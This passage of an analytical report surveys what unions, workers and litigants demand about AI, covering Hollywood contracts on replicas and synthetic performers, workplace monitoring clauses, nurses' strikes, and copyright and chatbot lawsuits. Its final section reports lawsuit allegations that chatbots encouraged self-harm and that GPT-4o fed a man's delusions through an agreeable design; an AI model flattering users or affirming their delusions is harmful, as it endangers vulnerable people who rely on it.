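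The guild also objects to some uses of AI outside script writing. It tells members to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because a transcript gives the studio written material it hasn't paid the writer for. A more accurate transcript would make that problem worse. In 2026, the guild's own employees at its western branch went on strike, and AI protections were among their demands.

### Making synthetic performers cost as much as people

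A synthetic performer is generated by AI but isn't a copy of any particular person. The best known is the "actress" Tilly Norwood. Because no individual's likeness is being copied, consent rules give actors little protection against a studio that uses a synthetic performer instead of hiring one of them.

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax" to remove the savings from using synthetic performers. Any production that used one would pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because studios weren't yet using synthetic performers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

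The two sides agreed on a different process.

1. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain over it on a fixed schedule.
2. The producer must show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human performer and a digital replica of one.
3. If they can't agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, a neutral decision-maker outside the courts. It can seek damages greater than the pay a human would have received.

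The contract doesn't define "significant additional value." Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said producers might, for example, cite a stunt that no human could perform or a character who is artificial. He expects the process to take about a month and argues that uncertainty about the result will discourage studios. AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026) quotes him conceding that the deal "doesn't rise quite to the level of a complete prohibition."

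Arbitration could discourage studios more or less than the proposed Tilly Tax would have. Suppose an actor would cost *w*. The tax would cost the studio *w* every time. Under arbitration, a studio that thinks it has a probability *p* of losing and paying damages *D* has an expected cost of *pD*. If that chance is one in four, the damages would have to be four times *w* to match the tax. Delay and legal fees add to the cost, but nobody can know how large *D* will be until arbitrators start deciding cases.

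Better AI could also make "significant additional value" easier to prove, but the comparison with digital replicas limits this effect. Crabtree-Ireland sees little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do. If both improve together, a synthetic performer gains no advantage over a replica, for which a real actor must consent and be paid.

These details matter more because the contracts are long. The writers' contract runs until May 1, 2030, and the actors' until June 30, 2030. A union generally can't strike over terms it has already agreed to while its contract is in force, so neither union can strike for better AI terms until its contract ends, however much the technology changes. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that the bargaining process will at least let the two sides work out rules on real projects as they arise.

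### What directors wanted

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) also settled without a strike in 2026. Its priorities were the health plan, jobs and AI, according to DGA (2026). The contract renews a 2023 rule that a person must do directors' work, and it gives directors control over AI-generated footage. Studios will also pay for a program that trains members to use AI.

The directors' terms on training data resemble the writers'. If studios license material for AI training, they must meet with the guild and bargain over any pay that may be due to members, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. The guild's effort to keep work for its members extends beyond AI to competition from other people. With some exceptions, the same contract limits actors and other non-directors to directing two episodes of a television series per season.

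### The AI clauses by target

The table sorts the main AI clauses in these contracts by what they protect or regulate. Here "training" means training AI models, not people.

| Target | Clause | Contract | Kind of objection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | AI-generated text is not literary or source material | Writers, 2023 | Deployment | WGA West |
| Consent | Companies can't require writers to use AI | Writers, 2023 | Deployment | WGA West |
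| Consent | Replicas require informed consent and fair pay, with some exceptions | Actors, 2023 and 2026 | Ownership | AFP |
| Consent | The same protections cover replicas made without a scan | Actors, 2026 | Ownership | Association of Talent Agents |
| Consent | Dubbing with a replica requires consent from July 2027 | Actors, 2026 | Ownership | Association of Talent Agents |
| Consent | Changes beyond the script the actor received require new consent | Actors, 2026 | Ownership | Association of Talent Agents |
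| Consent | Producers need a business reason to request a scan | Actors, 2026 | Ownership | Association of Talent Agents |
| Consent | Producers can't use replicas in a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work | Actors, 2026 | Ownership or deployment | Association of Talent Agents |
| Consent | Producers can't use replicas to show minors nude or in simulated sex | Actors, 2026 | Deployment | Association of Talent Agents |
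| Consent | Producers can't use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for unrelated purposes | Actors, 2026 | Ownership or surveillance | Association of Talent Agents |
| Consent | Producers must keep replicas secure and generally remain responsible if they transfer them | Actors, 2026 | Ownership | Association of Talent Agents |
| Pay | A writer who reworks an AI script earns a first writer's pay | Writers, 2023 | Deployment | WGA West |
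| Pay | Replicas the producer didn't make earn at least the daily rate | Actors, 2026 | Ownership | Association of Talent Agents |
| Replacement | Synthetic performers must bring "significant additional value" | Actors, 2026 | Deployment | Association of Talent Agents |
| Replacement | A person must do directors' work | Directors, 2023 and 2026 | Deployment | DGA |
| Replacement | Directors control AI-generated footage | Directors, 2026 | Deployment | DGA |
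| Replacement | Studios pay to teach directors AI skills | Directors, 2026 | Deployment | DGA |
| Training | The guild can still argue that training on scripts is prohibited | Writers, 2023 | Ownership | WGA West |
| Training | Studios must give notice of certain paid training licenses and discuss them on request | Writers and actors, 2026; similar terms for directors | Ownership | WGA, Association of Talent Agents, *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* |
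| Disclosure | Companies must tell writers if material they provide is AI-generated | Writers, 2023 | Deployment | WGA West |
| Disclosure | Companies must discuss their AI use twice a year if the guild asks | Writers, 2023 | Deployment | Fortune, WGA |
| Disclosure | Producers must normally give 48 hours' notice of replica work | Commercials, 2025 | Ownership | DLA Piper |
| Disclosure | Employers must report replica use within 90 days of release | Video games, 2025 | Ownership | Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz |

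None of these clauses sets a standard for how accurate or safe an AI model must be. They don't require studios to test a model for bias, for instance, or to compensate an actor whose replica mistranslates a line.

A few clauses come close to regulating the models themselves. An image generator that refused to produce sexual images of minors would help with one of them, but that clause applies to the producer whatever the software allows. The security rule is meant to stop people from stealing or misusing replicas, which could happen even if the model worked perfectly. Whether a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" depends partly on how good it is, but that standard only determines whether a studio may use it.

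Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, expects the same priorities to continue. In *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, it tells employers to prepare for further demands on training data, transparency, pay, consent and the protection of human jobs, a list that does not include model safety.

One reason is that Hollywood unions bargain with studios, most of which don't build leading AI models. Amazon does, but it takes part in these talks as a film and television producer. A writer worried about a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice would have to raise that concern elsewhere.

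### Whose views the contracts represent

Labor law also narrows what unions bargain over. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they can refuse to negotiate over most other subjects. A union can therefore press a studio much more easily about replacing actors with AI than about the risk of human extinction. So the absence of AI safety clauses is poor evidence that writers and actors don't care about AI safety.

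Union leaders and their committees also draft the demands, though members can vote on them. More than 97% of the writers who voted approved the guild's 2026 bargaining agenda, which covered pay, health care and AI, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda*. They voted on the agenda as a whole, so the result doesn't show how they ranked the three issues.

Turnout limits what the final votes can show. Actors approved their 2026 contract by 91.42%, but only 19.25% returned a ballot, so only about 18% of eligible members voted yes, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Fewer than half of the writers voted on their contract. The directors' guild described its 2026 approval as overwhelming but didn't announce figures. In 2023, 41% of its eligible members voted, a record for the guild, according to DGA (2023). Some nonvoters may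 have been content with the contract or sure that it would pass.

Members also had to accept or reject each contract as a whole. A writer who thought the AI terms were too weak might have voted yes to save the health plan, and an actor might have voted no because of pension changes. Rejecting a deal also doesn't guarantee a better one. During the vote after the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA warned members that if they voted no, the studios would have to keep bargaining but couldn't be forced to improve their offer.

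Some actors would consider anything short of an outright ban on AI and synthetic performers a failure, according to *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel. Crabtree-Ireland told AFP that members feel more secure than in 2023 but still have "a very, very strong concern about AI," especially because the tools have improved so much.

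The writers' guild can raise other issues when it lobbies, because labor law doesn't limit that agenda. It has endorsed a bill to develop technical standards for labeling AI-generated content, which might require changes to AI systems. But at least eight of the 11 policy actions that WGA West lists concern copyright or the use of writers' work to train AI.

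## What other workers demand

Unions outside Hollywood also bargain mainly over how employers use AI. They ask for training, notice of new technology, limits on monitoring and a person to make final decisions. Nurses complain about AI's mistakes more than most workers do, because those mistakes can injure patients. But they still usually ask for staff and authority rather than better software.

### What the contracts contain

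For the UC Berkeley Labor Center's *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 American union contracts and collected technology clauses from over 175 of them, or roughly a third. That share doesn't measure how many contracts cover AI, because the inventory is meant to show the range of strategies unions have tried and includes long-standing clauses on older technology.

A survey gives a rough idea of how many workers have such clauses. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, asked 1,634 American union members in early 2025 what their contracts require of employers that track workers electronically. The most common requirement, reported by 23%, was notice before the employer introduces a new tool. A right to an explanation of how the employer will use the data was reported by 18%, and a right to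 correct the data by 12%. In all, 38% reported at least one such clause, while 42% didn't know.

With so many members unsure, actual coverage could be well above 38%. Some members who gave a definite answer may also have been wrong. Among members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. If unions were responding to the recent spread of AI, newer contracts should have been more likely to include one.

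The best count of agreements by subject is in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services sectors*, for which Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues coded about 30 agreements that mention AI or automated management, half of them Spanish.

| Subject of the clause | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Training staff or managers to use AI | 22 |
| Involving workers or unions when new technology arrives | 18 |
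| Working time and the right to disconnect after hours | 14 |
| Obeying privacy law | 12 |
| Involving workers or unions in data protection | 11 |
| Monitoring workers | 3 |
| Hiring, organizing work and rating workers | 1 |

Another 14 agreements had clauses on other subjects. Software quality is not among the listed subjects, although a trained employee may catch more of the software's errors.

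The agreements show what employers accepted, which can differ from what unions want most. The researchers also surveyed European union officials, and 90 answered the questions on bargaining. Only 13% were bargaining over a right to overturn automated decisions, but another 68% wanted to, the highest figure for any subject listed. Such a right would help a worker whom the software had confused with someone else, or a driver whom it had correctly recorded as late when a closed road had caused the delay.

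Neither the American survey nor the European count has a category for job security, but French data suggest that it matters a great deal. *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), by the European Union research agency Eurofound, cites a study that found 34.7% of French company agreements addressing AI also mentioned employment, compared with 3.9% of all French company agreements. Eurofound also reports that only 110 of 1,773 Spanish agreements in 2023, or about 6%, regulated new technology of any kind.

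### Software that assigns, times and rates work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a supervisor's job, such as assigning tasks, setting time limits and rating workers. Trucking companies install cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road. Call centers use AI that tracks the emotional tone of conversations and suggests what to say next. In a 2024 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, 69% of American workers reported some electronic monitoring, and 40% said automated systems helped set their schedules or tasks.

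Workers rarely complain that these systems measure badly. In that survey, people whose employers monitored them more intensely were more likely to say that they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, and to report anxiety and injuries. The survey can't show that monitoring caused the injuries, since employers may monitor dangerous jobs more closely. But if the pace is the problem, accurate timing doesn't solve it. For example, a call center might set each month's target at the previous month's average call length. Staff who hurry to meet a 15-minute target might bring the average down to 14 minutes, which would become the new target, and more precise timing would only let the call center enforce it more strictly.

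Nurses who answer patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, describe this kind of pressure. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026) reports the accounts of seven current and former nurses. According to CalMatters, which published the same investigation, they said managers routinely criticize nurses or summon them to performance meetings for spending more than 15 minutes on a call. Call time also affects nurses' monthly scores. Software is meant to predict each day whether they are being unproductive, and AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice.

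Software that scores empathy might mistake a calm voice for a cold one, which is a question of model behavior. A better model could fix that, but the nurses would still be scored on their empathy and still have a reason to hurry a frightened patient. Seven people can't speak for all of Kaiser's nurses, and these seven came forward as their union was starting to negotiate a new contract. But their complaint matches one from Birte Dedden of UNI Europa, a European federation of service unions, who says that when contact centers combine AI with algorithmic management, "productivity goes up, but so do burnout, stress, and health risks" (WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026)).

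Unions' advice to their negotiators shows what they would like to win. The machinists' union suggests language that prohibits monitoring, with a clause requiring advance notice as a fallback if the employer insists (IAM's *Protecting Worker Privacy Electronic Surveillance Contract Language*). Notice may therefore be the most common clause in the American survey because employers refuse to give more. AFSCME, which represents public employees, recommends bargaining before any new monitoring begins. Its sample language also requires someone to independently verify any "automated inference" and bars employers from disciplining a worker on that basis alone (AFSCME's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026)). That clause addresses error, but by having a person check the inference.

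In a rare case among European agreements, a union got a company to change its software. Brunnerová and colleagues report that in 2019 the GMB union and the delivery company Hermes agreed that Hermes would modify its automated payment system so that British drivers always received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them later. But if the system was applying the company's own pay rules, the drivers were objecting to those rules rather than the software.

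In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr accepted full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions in a 2024 contract with the union 3F, according to Eurofound. The contract also treats all Hilfr cleaners as employees. Hilfr must explain and justify the algorithms' decisions, and cleaners can challenge them through Denmark's system for resolving labor disputes. Under these terms, Hilfr could not argue, as Air Canada did about its chatbot, that the software was responsible for its own actions.

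Few unions are equipped to negotiate terms this specific. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with algorithms. A clause also has little effect if managers ignore it or members don't know it exists.

### Nurses and mistakes that reach patients

In 2024, members of the California Nurses Association protested against what they called "untested" technology at Kaiser. Their president, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, gave Local News Matters a hypothetical example of how AI that sorts patients' messages might fail. A patient recovering from a heart attack might ask for a nitroglycerin refill because of chest discomfort. The software might react to the word "medication" and send the message to a pharmacy as nonurgent, while a nurse would recognize a possible emergency. Kaiser said its tools empower nurses and support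 its mission.

This is a model behavior objection, which software that recognizes chest pain could address. The union wanted technology tested, which developers and hospitals could do, but its main demand was that workers and unions take part in every stage of development and "be empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace," according to 404 Media. The union's national parent, National Nurses United, has also warned that AI monitoring would produce "excessive, if not faulty, alerts" that distract nurses from patients who are getting worse. Better software could reduce the false alerts, but hospitals would still need enough nurses to respond to the accurate ones.

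Staffing was also the leading issue in New York City's largest nursing strike in decades. The strike began on January 12, 2026, and involved about 15,000 nurses at three hospital systems, according to HealthDay's *Final group of striking nurses returns to work in New York*. Before the strike, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) listed safe staffing first among its six demands and AI safeguards fifth, just ahead of pay and benefits (HealthLeaders). The order can't be an exact ranking, since pay is the lowest priority for few unions. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts on February 11 (WTOP's *Union and New York hospital system reach a tentative deal*, 2026). Those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and settled later that month. All the contracts included raises of more than 12% over three years, more staff and protections concerning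 AI.

The protections have already led to a dispute. NYSNA says that Montefiore has since laid off nurses in the Bronx and is replacing them with AI, which the union calls a breach of the new contract (NYSNA's *Bronx needs real nurses not AI*). A city council member who backed the nurses called on Montefiore to stop the layoffs and discuss any plan for technology that could "replace real nurses or compromise patient care." These are separate objections, because AI that did the nurses' work safely would still replace them.

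Nurses elsewhere have also combined demands about AI and staffing. In September 2026, nurses at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, rallied outside an AI forum and urged their employer to invest in staff (Kuchno, 2026, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on October 26 after threatening to strike, mainly over staffing (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). It was their first contract with limits on AI (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*). Like Hollywood workers, nurses tend to win AI clauses as part of a larger package.

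The union for Kaiser's mental health workers has complained to a regulator that an online tool screens patients without real-time review by a clinician, which it alleges violates California law (CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026)). According to KQED, the union also alleges in the complaint that Kaiser relies on unlicensed clerical staff to recommend care. The union wants licensed clinicians to make these decisions, so it would object to the use of clerical staff even if Kaiser used no AI.

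Harimandir Khalsa, a clinician who assesses patients at a Kaiser center in Walnut Creek, has seen her team shrink from nine people to three in just over three years as software took over some of the work. On a typical day, up to a third of her calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care (Romeo, 2026, in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients*). It isn't clear from her account how much of this is due to bad software and how much to the loss of six colleagues. More clinicians would help in either case, which may explain why health workers ask for them.

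*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) examines Kaiser's 2025 deal with other workers, represented by the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The deal brings employees into decisions about AI (MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*), which comes close to what the California nurses demanded in 2024. Workers involved in these decisions could ask for a better model or reject a good one.

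### Docks, trucks and newsrooms

Dockworkers have made one of the strongest demands against automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Its leaders wanted a complete ban on automation, including machines that still need some human control. The six-year contract that members ratified in February 2025 kept an existing ban on fully automated equipment but allowed ports to add some semi-automated cranes if they also added workers. Much of this machinery is not AI in the modern sense, but the dockworkers' objection, like others based on job loss, would remain even if the machines worked perfectly.

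The dockworkers had unusual leverage, since shipping companies can't move the port of New York abroad. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) found that negotiations over AI worked better where employers could not easily escape them, for example by moving the work elsewhere.

Truck drivers have relied more on legislators. The Teamsters, the main American truck drivers' union, backed California bills to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and another in 2024. The union argued that driverless trucks endanger other people on the road and eliminate good jobs. Better driving software would answer the safety argument but strengthen the one about jobs. Requiring a person in the cab addresses both, so we can't tell from support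 for it which argument matters more to drivers.

Journalists have a professional reason to care about errors, because a false sentence can appear under their publication's name. Politico's union contract requires 60 days' notice of technology that would significantly change members' work, and human oversight when the news outlet uses AI to gather news. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products, one that published live summaries of political events and another that wrote reports for subscribers. The union had pointed to mistakes in the products' output, but the contract doesn't set a maximum error rate, and even a flawless summary could have violated it if it appeared without notice.

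### Technology employees and the pace of AI

Workers at AI companies rarely have a union contract, so they mostly protest through petitions and open letters. These can cover subjects that American employers may refuse to bargain over, such as the company's choice of customers.

Google employees who campaigned against Project Maven objected to the Pentagon's use of their work. Google let the Maven contract expire and promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees who had signed the petition had no union contract that they could ask an arbitrator to enforce.

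The later campaign against Project Nimbus was less successful. Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government under this 2021 deal, worth about $1.2 billion. Employees feared that Israel would use the technology against Palestinians. Google said the contract was not directed at sensitive military work, and it fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024. The Maven and Nimbus campaigns both opposed a customer and what it might do with the technology. More accurate analysis of drone footage would have made Maven more useful to the Pentagon, and therefore more objectionable to the protesting employees.

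Some technology workers organize unions, and their concerns resemble those of other employees. Belasco (2026), in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America*, writes that IT workers at the University of California won't stand by while people use AI "in dubious ways." He opens with Meta's decision to lay off more than 8,000 people in one month as it deployed AI.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to control the pace of AI development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter had 1,134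 signatures by July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total later reached 1,171.

The signers asked for a way to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, so someone could sign while hoping it would never be needed. News coverage, such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), made the request sound stronger than it was.

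Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, objected to a race without assurances that AI will be safe, well governed and in the public interest. Proof that future systems would behave as intended would address much of the worry about control, as with PauseAI's demands, but not Weidinger's concern about the public interest.

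The signers also differ from the employees who opposed Maven because many of them run the companies, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter is therefore poor evidence of a conflict between AI workers and their managers. It is better evidence that people who know the technology well worry about its pace, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree, because those colleagues had no opposing letter to sign.

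## What lawsuits against AI companies allege and ask for

People can sue an AI company even if they have no contract with it and no say in its plans. The complaint that begins a lawsuit sets out what the company allegedly did, which law this would violate (the legal theory), and the remedy the plaintiff wants the court to order, such as payment, deletion of data or a change in the product.

The remedy a plaintiff requests is usually the best guide to what would satisfy them. A mother whose son died after months of conversations with a chatbot might accuse the company of putting growth ahead of safety, sue on the theory that its product was defective, and ask the court to make the company program the chatbot to end such conversations. Her request suggests she wants the company to change the product, not abolish it. But money is the usual remedy in American civil courts, so plaintiffs ask for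 it even when they care more about something else. Legal theories are less revealing, because lawyers choose the ones most likely to win and often use several at once. The facts alleged in a complaint are one side's account until a court tests them.

### How many suits there are

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) shows 138 US copyright suits against AI companies as of August 29, up from 72 the previous December. In February, when the US total was 81, ChatGPT Is Eating the World also counted 26 suits in other countries, 12 of them in Canada.

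The site tracks only copyright suits, and its map still lists cases that have settled. Its *Updated Master Chart of copyright, DMCA and other claims* (2025) keeps claims that judges have dismissed, in case an appeals court revives them. The chart leaves out a suit in which the technology company Brave Software asked a court to declare that it had not infringed. Each suit counts once, so one author's case adds as much to the total as a class action over nearly half a million books.

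In a broader count, the consulting firm J.S. Held had tracked 426 AI-related suits by the end of June 2026, most of them also over copyright and other creators' claims, according to AAP, an Australian news agency. J.S. Held recorded 42 new suits in the second quarter, 35% more than in the first, and product liability suits became noticeably more common.

The mix of cases is very different in a count that goes beyond suits against AI companies. The Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond regulation* describes a dataset of 500 court cases involving AI, of which only 56 (11%) concern intellectual property. The largest group, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession, and another 49 cases concern government agencies' use of AI. A list of suits against AI companies would leave out most disputes of those two kinds.

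George Washington University's *DAIL* database of AI litigation includes cases about hiring, credit, criminal sentencing and self-driving car accidents. It tracks cases from the complaint onward because waiting for published decisions could put it a year or two behind, its creator says in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*. Counting complaints shows early what people object to, but it gives hopeless cases the same weight as strong ones.

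### Copying to train and output that repeats a work

American copyright law generally lets owners decide who may copy their work. AI companies rely on an exception called fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the copying, especially whether it is "transformative," meaning that it produces something new
- the nature of the original work
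- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the market for the original

No formula combines the factors, so two judges can agree that a use is transformative and still disagree about whether it is fair.

*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026) divides copyright suits into those about inputs and those about outputs. Input suits concern training, in which a developer copies books, articles or songs into a dataset and adjusts a model to better predict what comes next in them. Users never see those copies. Output suits concern what the system produces, such as an answer that repeats several paragraphs of a news article.

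An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks text or images that match a protected work. This model-level fix can't undo copying done during training. It would largely resolve only one of the seven prominent cases below.

| Case | Main complaint | Would an output filter resolve it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Piracy of books and training on them | No | Settled for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026 |
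| Kadrey v. Meta | Piracy of books and training on them | No | Meta won on training in 2025, and the authors want an appeals court to review the piracy ruling |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Training a rival search engine | No | Thomson Reuters won on appeal in September 2026 |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Training on articles and answers that repeat them | Only the complaint about answers | Fair use ruling pending in November 2026 |
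| Record labels v. Suno and Udio | Training on recordings | Mostly not | Partly settled, with licenses |
| Disney v. Midjourney | Images of the studios' characters | Mostly | Filed in 2025 and undecided in August 2026 |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Song lyrics in answers and in the model itself | Only the complaint about answers | GEMA won in November 2025, subject to appeal |

### What authors won from Anthropic

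The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books to train its Claude models. The law firm Finnegan notes that they did not allege that Claude would ever give users copies of their work. Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* explains that Claude has a filter to prevent that, but the filter clearly didn't resolve the authors' objection to the copying, since they sued anyway.

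Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and bought others, tore off their bindings and scanned the pages, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was "quintessentially transformative" and therefore fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was a separate infringement (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026, *AI Litigation Roundup*).

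Anthropic settled the piracy claims before trial. It will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). About 350 authors opted out, some of them to sue on their own.

Anthropic is therefore paying for how it got the books, not for training on them. Buying a copy of each for $20 would have cost less than $10 million, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic could then have trained on them without anyone's permission. Authors got money but not the right to refuse to have their books used for training.

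On June 25, 2025, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar suit but was much more sympathetic to authors. He thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal "in most cases," because a model can flood the market with similar works, according to slides by the law professor Contreras (2026). Meta won because the authors presented too little evidence of this harm.

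This argument is called market dilution. A romance novelist could lose sales to thousands of generated romances even if none of them repeats her sentences. An output filter would let them all through, and she would lose more readers if the model wrote better romances. Market dilution is therefore a clear example of an ownership objection that survives the counterfactual test.

### Appeals and pending cases

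On September 29, 2026, Thomson Reuters won the first American appeals court ruling on AI training. It had accused Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, of copying thousands of its headnotes (summaries of points of law) to train a competing search engine. Ross' search engine directed users to court opinions and did not generate text, so an output filter would have had nothing to block. Ross shut it down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

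The ruling may not apply to many cases beyond Ross. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case," according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. A chatbot also competes less directly with a novel than one legal search engine does with another. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the judges misapplied "merger," the rule that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea when there are only a few ways to express it.

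The New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft could matter much more. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and the court has since combined its case with others by news organizations and authors, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Sarah Silverman, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In August 2026 the judge dismissed some of the Times' claims but kept its main claim, that the companies directly infringed its copyright. In early November, publishers claiming rights to 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

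OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday" and argues that fair use has long helped innovation. On October 30 it published excerpts from 20 court filings that support its position, including one by the federal government. The publishers reply that the companies want to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. It argued that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agrees, OpenAI could address the problem by changing what ChatGPT puts in its answers, and publishers who object to the training itself would get nothing.

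The publishers want damages for each article. In its original complaint, the Times also asked the court to order the destruction of models and training datasets that contain its work. OpenAI could satisfy that request by retraining its models without the articles, but not by making its existing models more truthful.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney mainly over its outputs, since users could ask for a well-known character and get one. The studios argued that Midjourney already blocked violence and nudity and could block their characters in the same way. Ryan and colleagues see copyright suits in general shifting from training to outputs. If they are right, filters will resolve more of these disputes than they have so far.

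Music companies have shown more interest in licenses. The record labels' suits against Suno and Udio, which generate songs, have led to settlements that let the AI companies use music for a fee. By late August, two of the three labels that sued Udio's developer had settled, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A label that agrees to license its catalog evidently objected to the terms of training rather than to the existence of AI music, though its artists may disagree.

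A German ruling on song lyrics went further than any of these American decisions. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by repeating the lyrics and that the models contained copies of them, since simple prompts could retrieve them. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

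Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter could stop ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics but would leave copies in the model. A training method that kept models from memorizing songs might prevent both the display and the copies. GEMA's members would probably still want to be paid, because GEMA's business is selling licenses.

### Suits over chatbots and self-harm

Families who sue over chatbots want the chatbots to behave differently, so their suits are much better evidence of opposition to AI models than the copyright cases are. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let her wrongful death and product liability claims go ahead. Since January 2026, Character.AI and Google have settled several suits over harm to users, according to Ryan and colleagues.

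Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. California has since grouped roughly a dozen similar suits into a single proceeding. The Raines are asking for damages and several other kinds of relief.

- *Changes to the model or its safeguards.* ChatGPT would refuse requests about methods of self-harm, with no way around the refusal, and would end conversations on the subject.
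- *Changes to who can use it.* OpenAI would verify users' ages and require parental consent and controls for minors.
- *Changes to the company's conduct.* OpenAI would warn users about psychological dependence and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

The Raines therefore mainly want the model to behave better, although they evidently don't trust OpenAI to ensure this without outside checks. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the month after they sued. Character.AI went further by banning open-ended chats for minors, but still allowed them for adults.

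Such suits also involve adults, whom parental controls would not have helped. A *Complaint* (2026) filed in San Francisco in April alleges that OpenAI's GPT-4o fed the delusions of a 53-year-old entrepreneur. According to the complaint, the model convinced him that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him, and told him that helicopters were monitoring him.

These suits expose a weakness in the counterfactual test. OpenAI did not intend to encourage anyone's delusions, but the lawyers blame a deliberate design that treated every premise as worth exploring. If the company wanted an agreeable chatbot, then the model behaved as intended and the objection remains, even though changing the model would resolve it. The objection is to both the model's behavior and the company's decision to aim for that behavior, so better engineering would help only if OpenAI first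 decided to build a less agreeable product.

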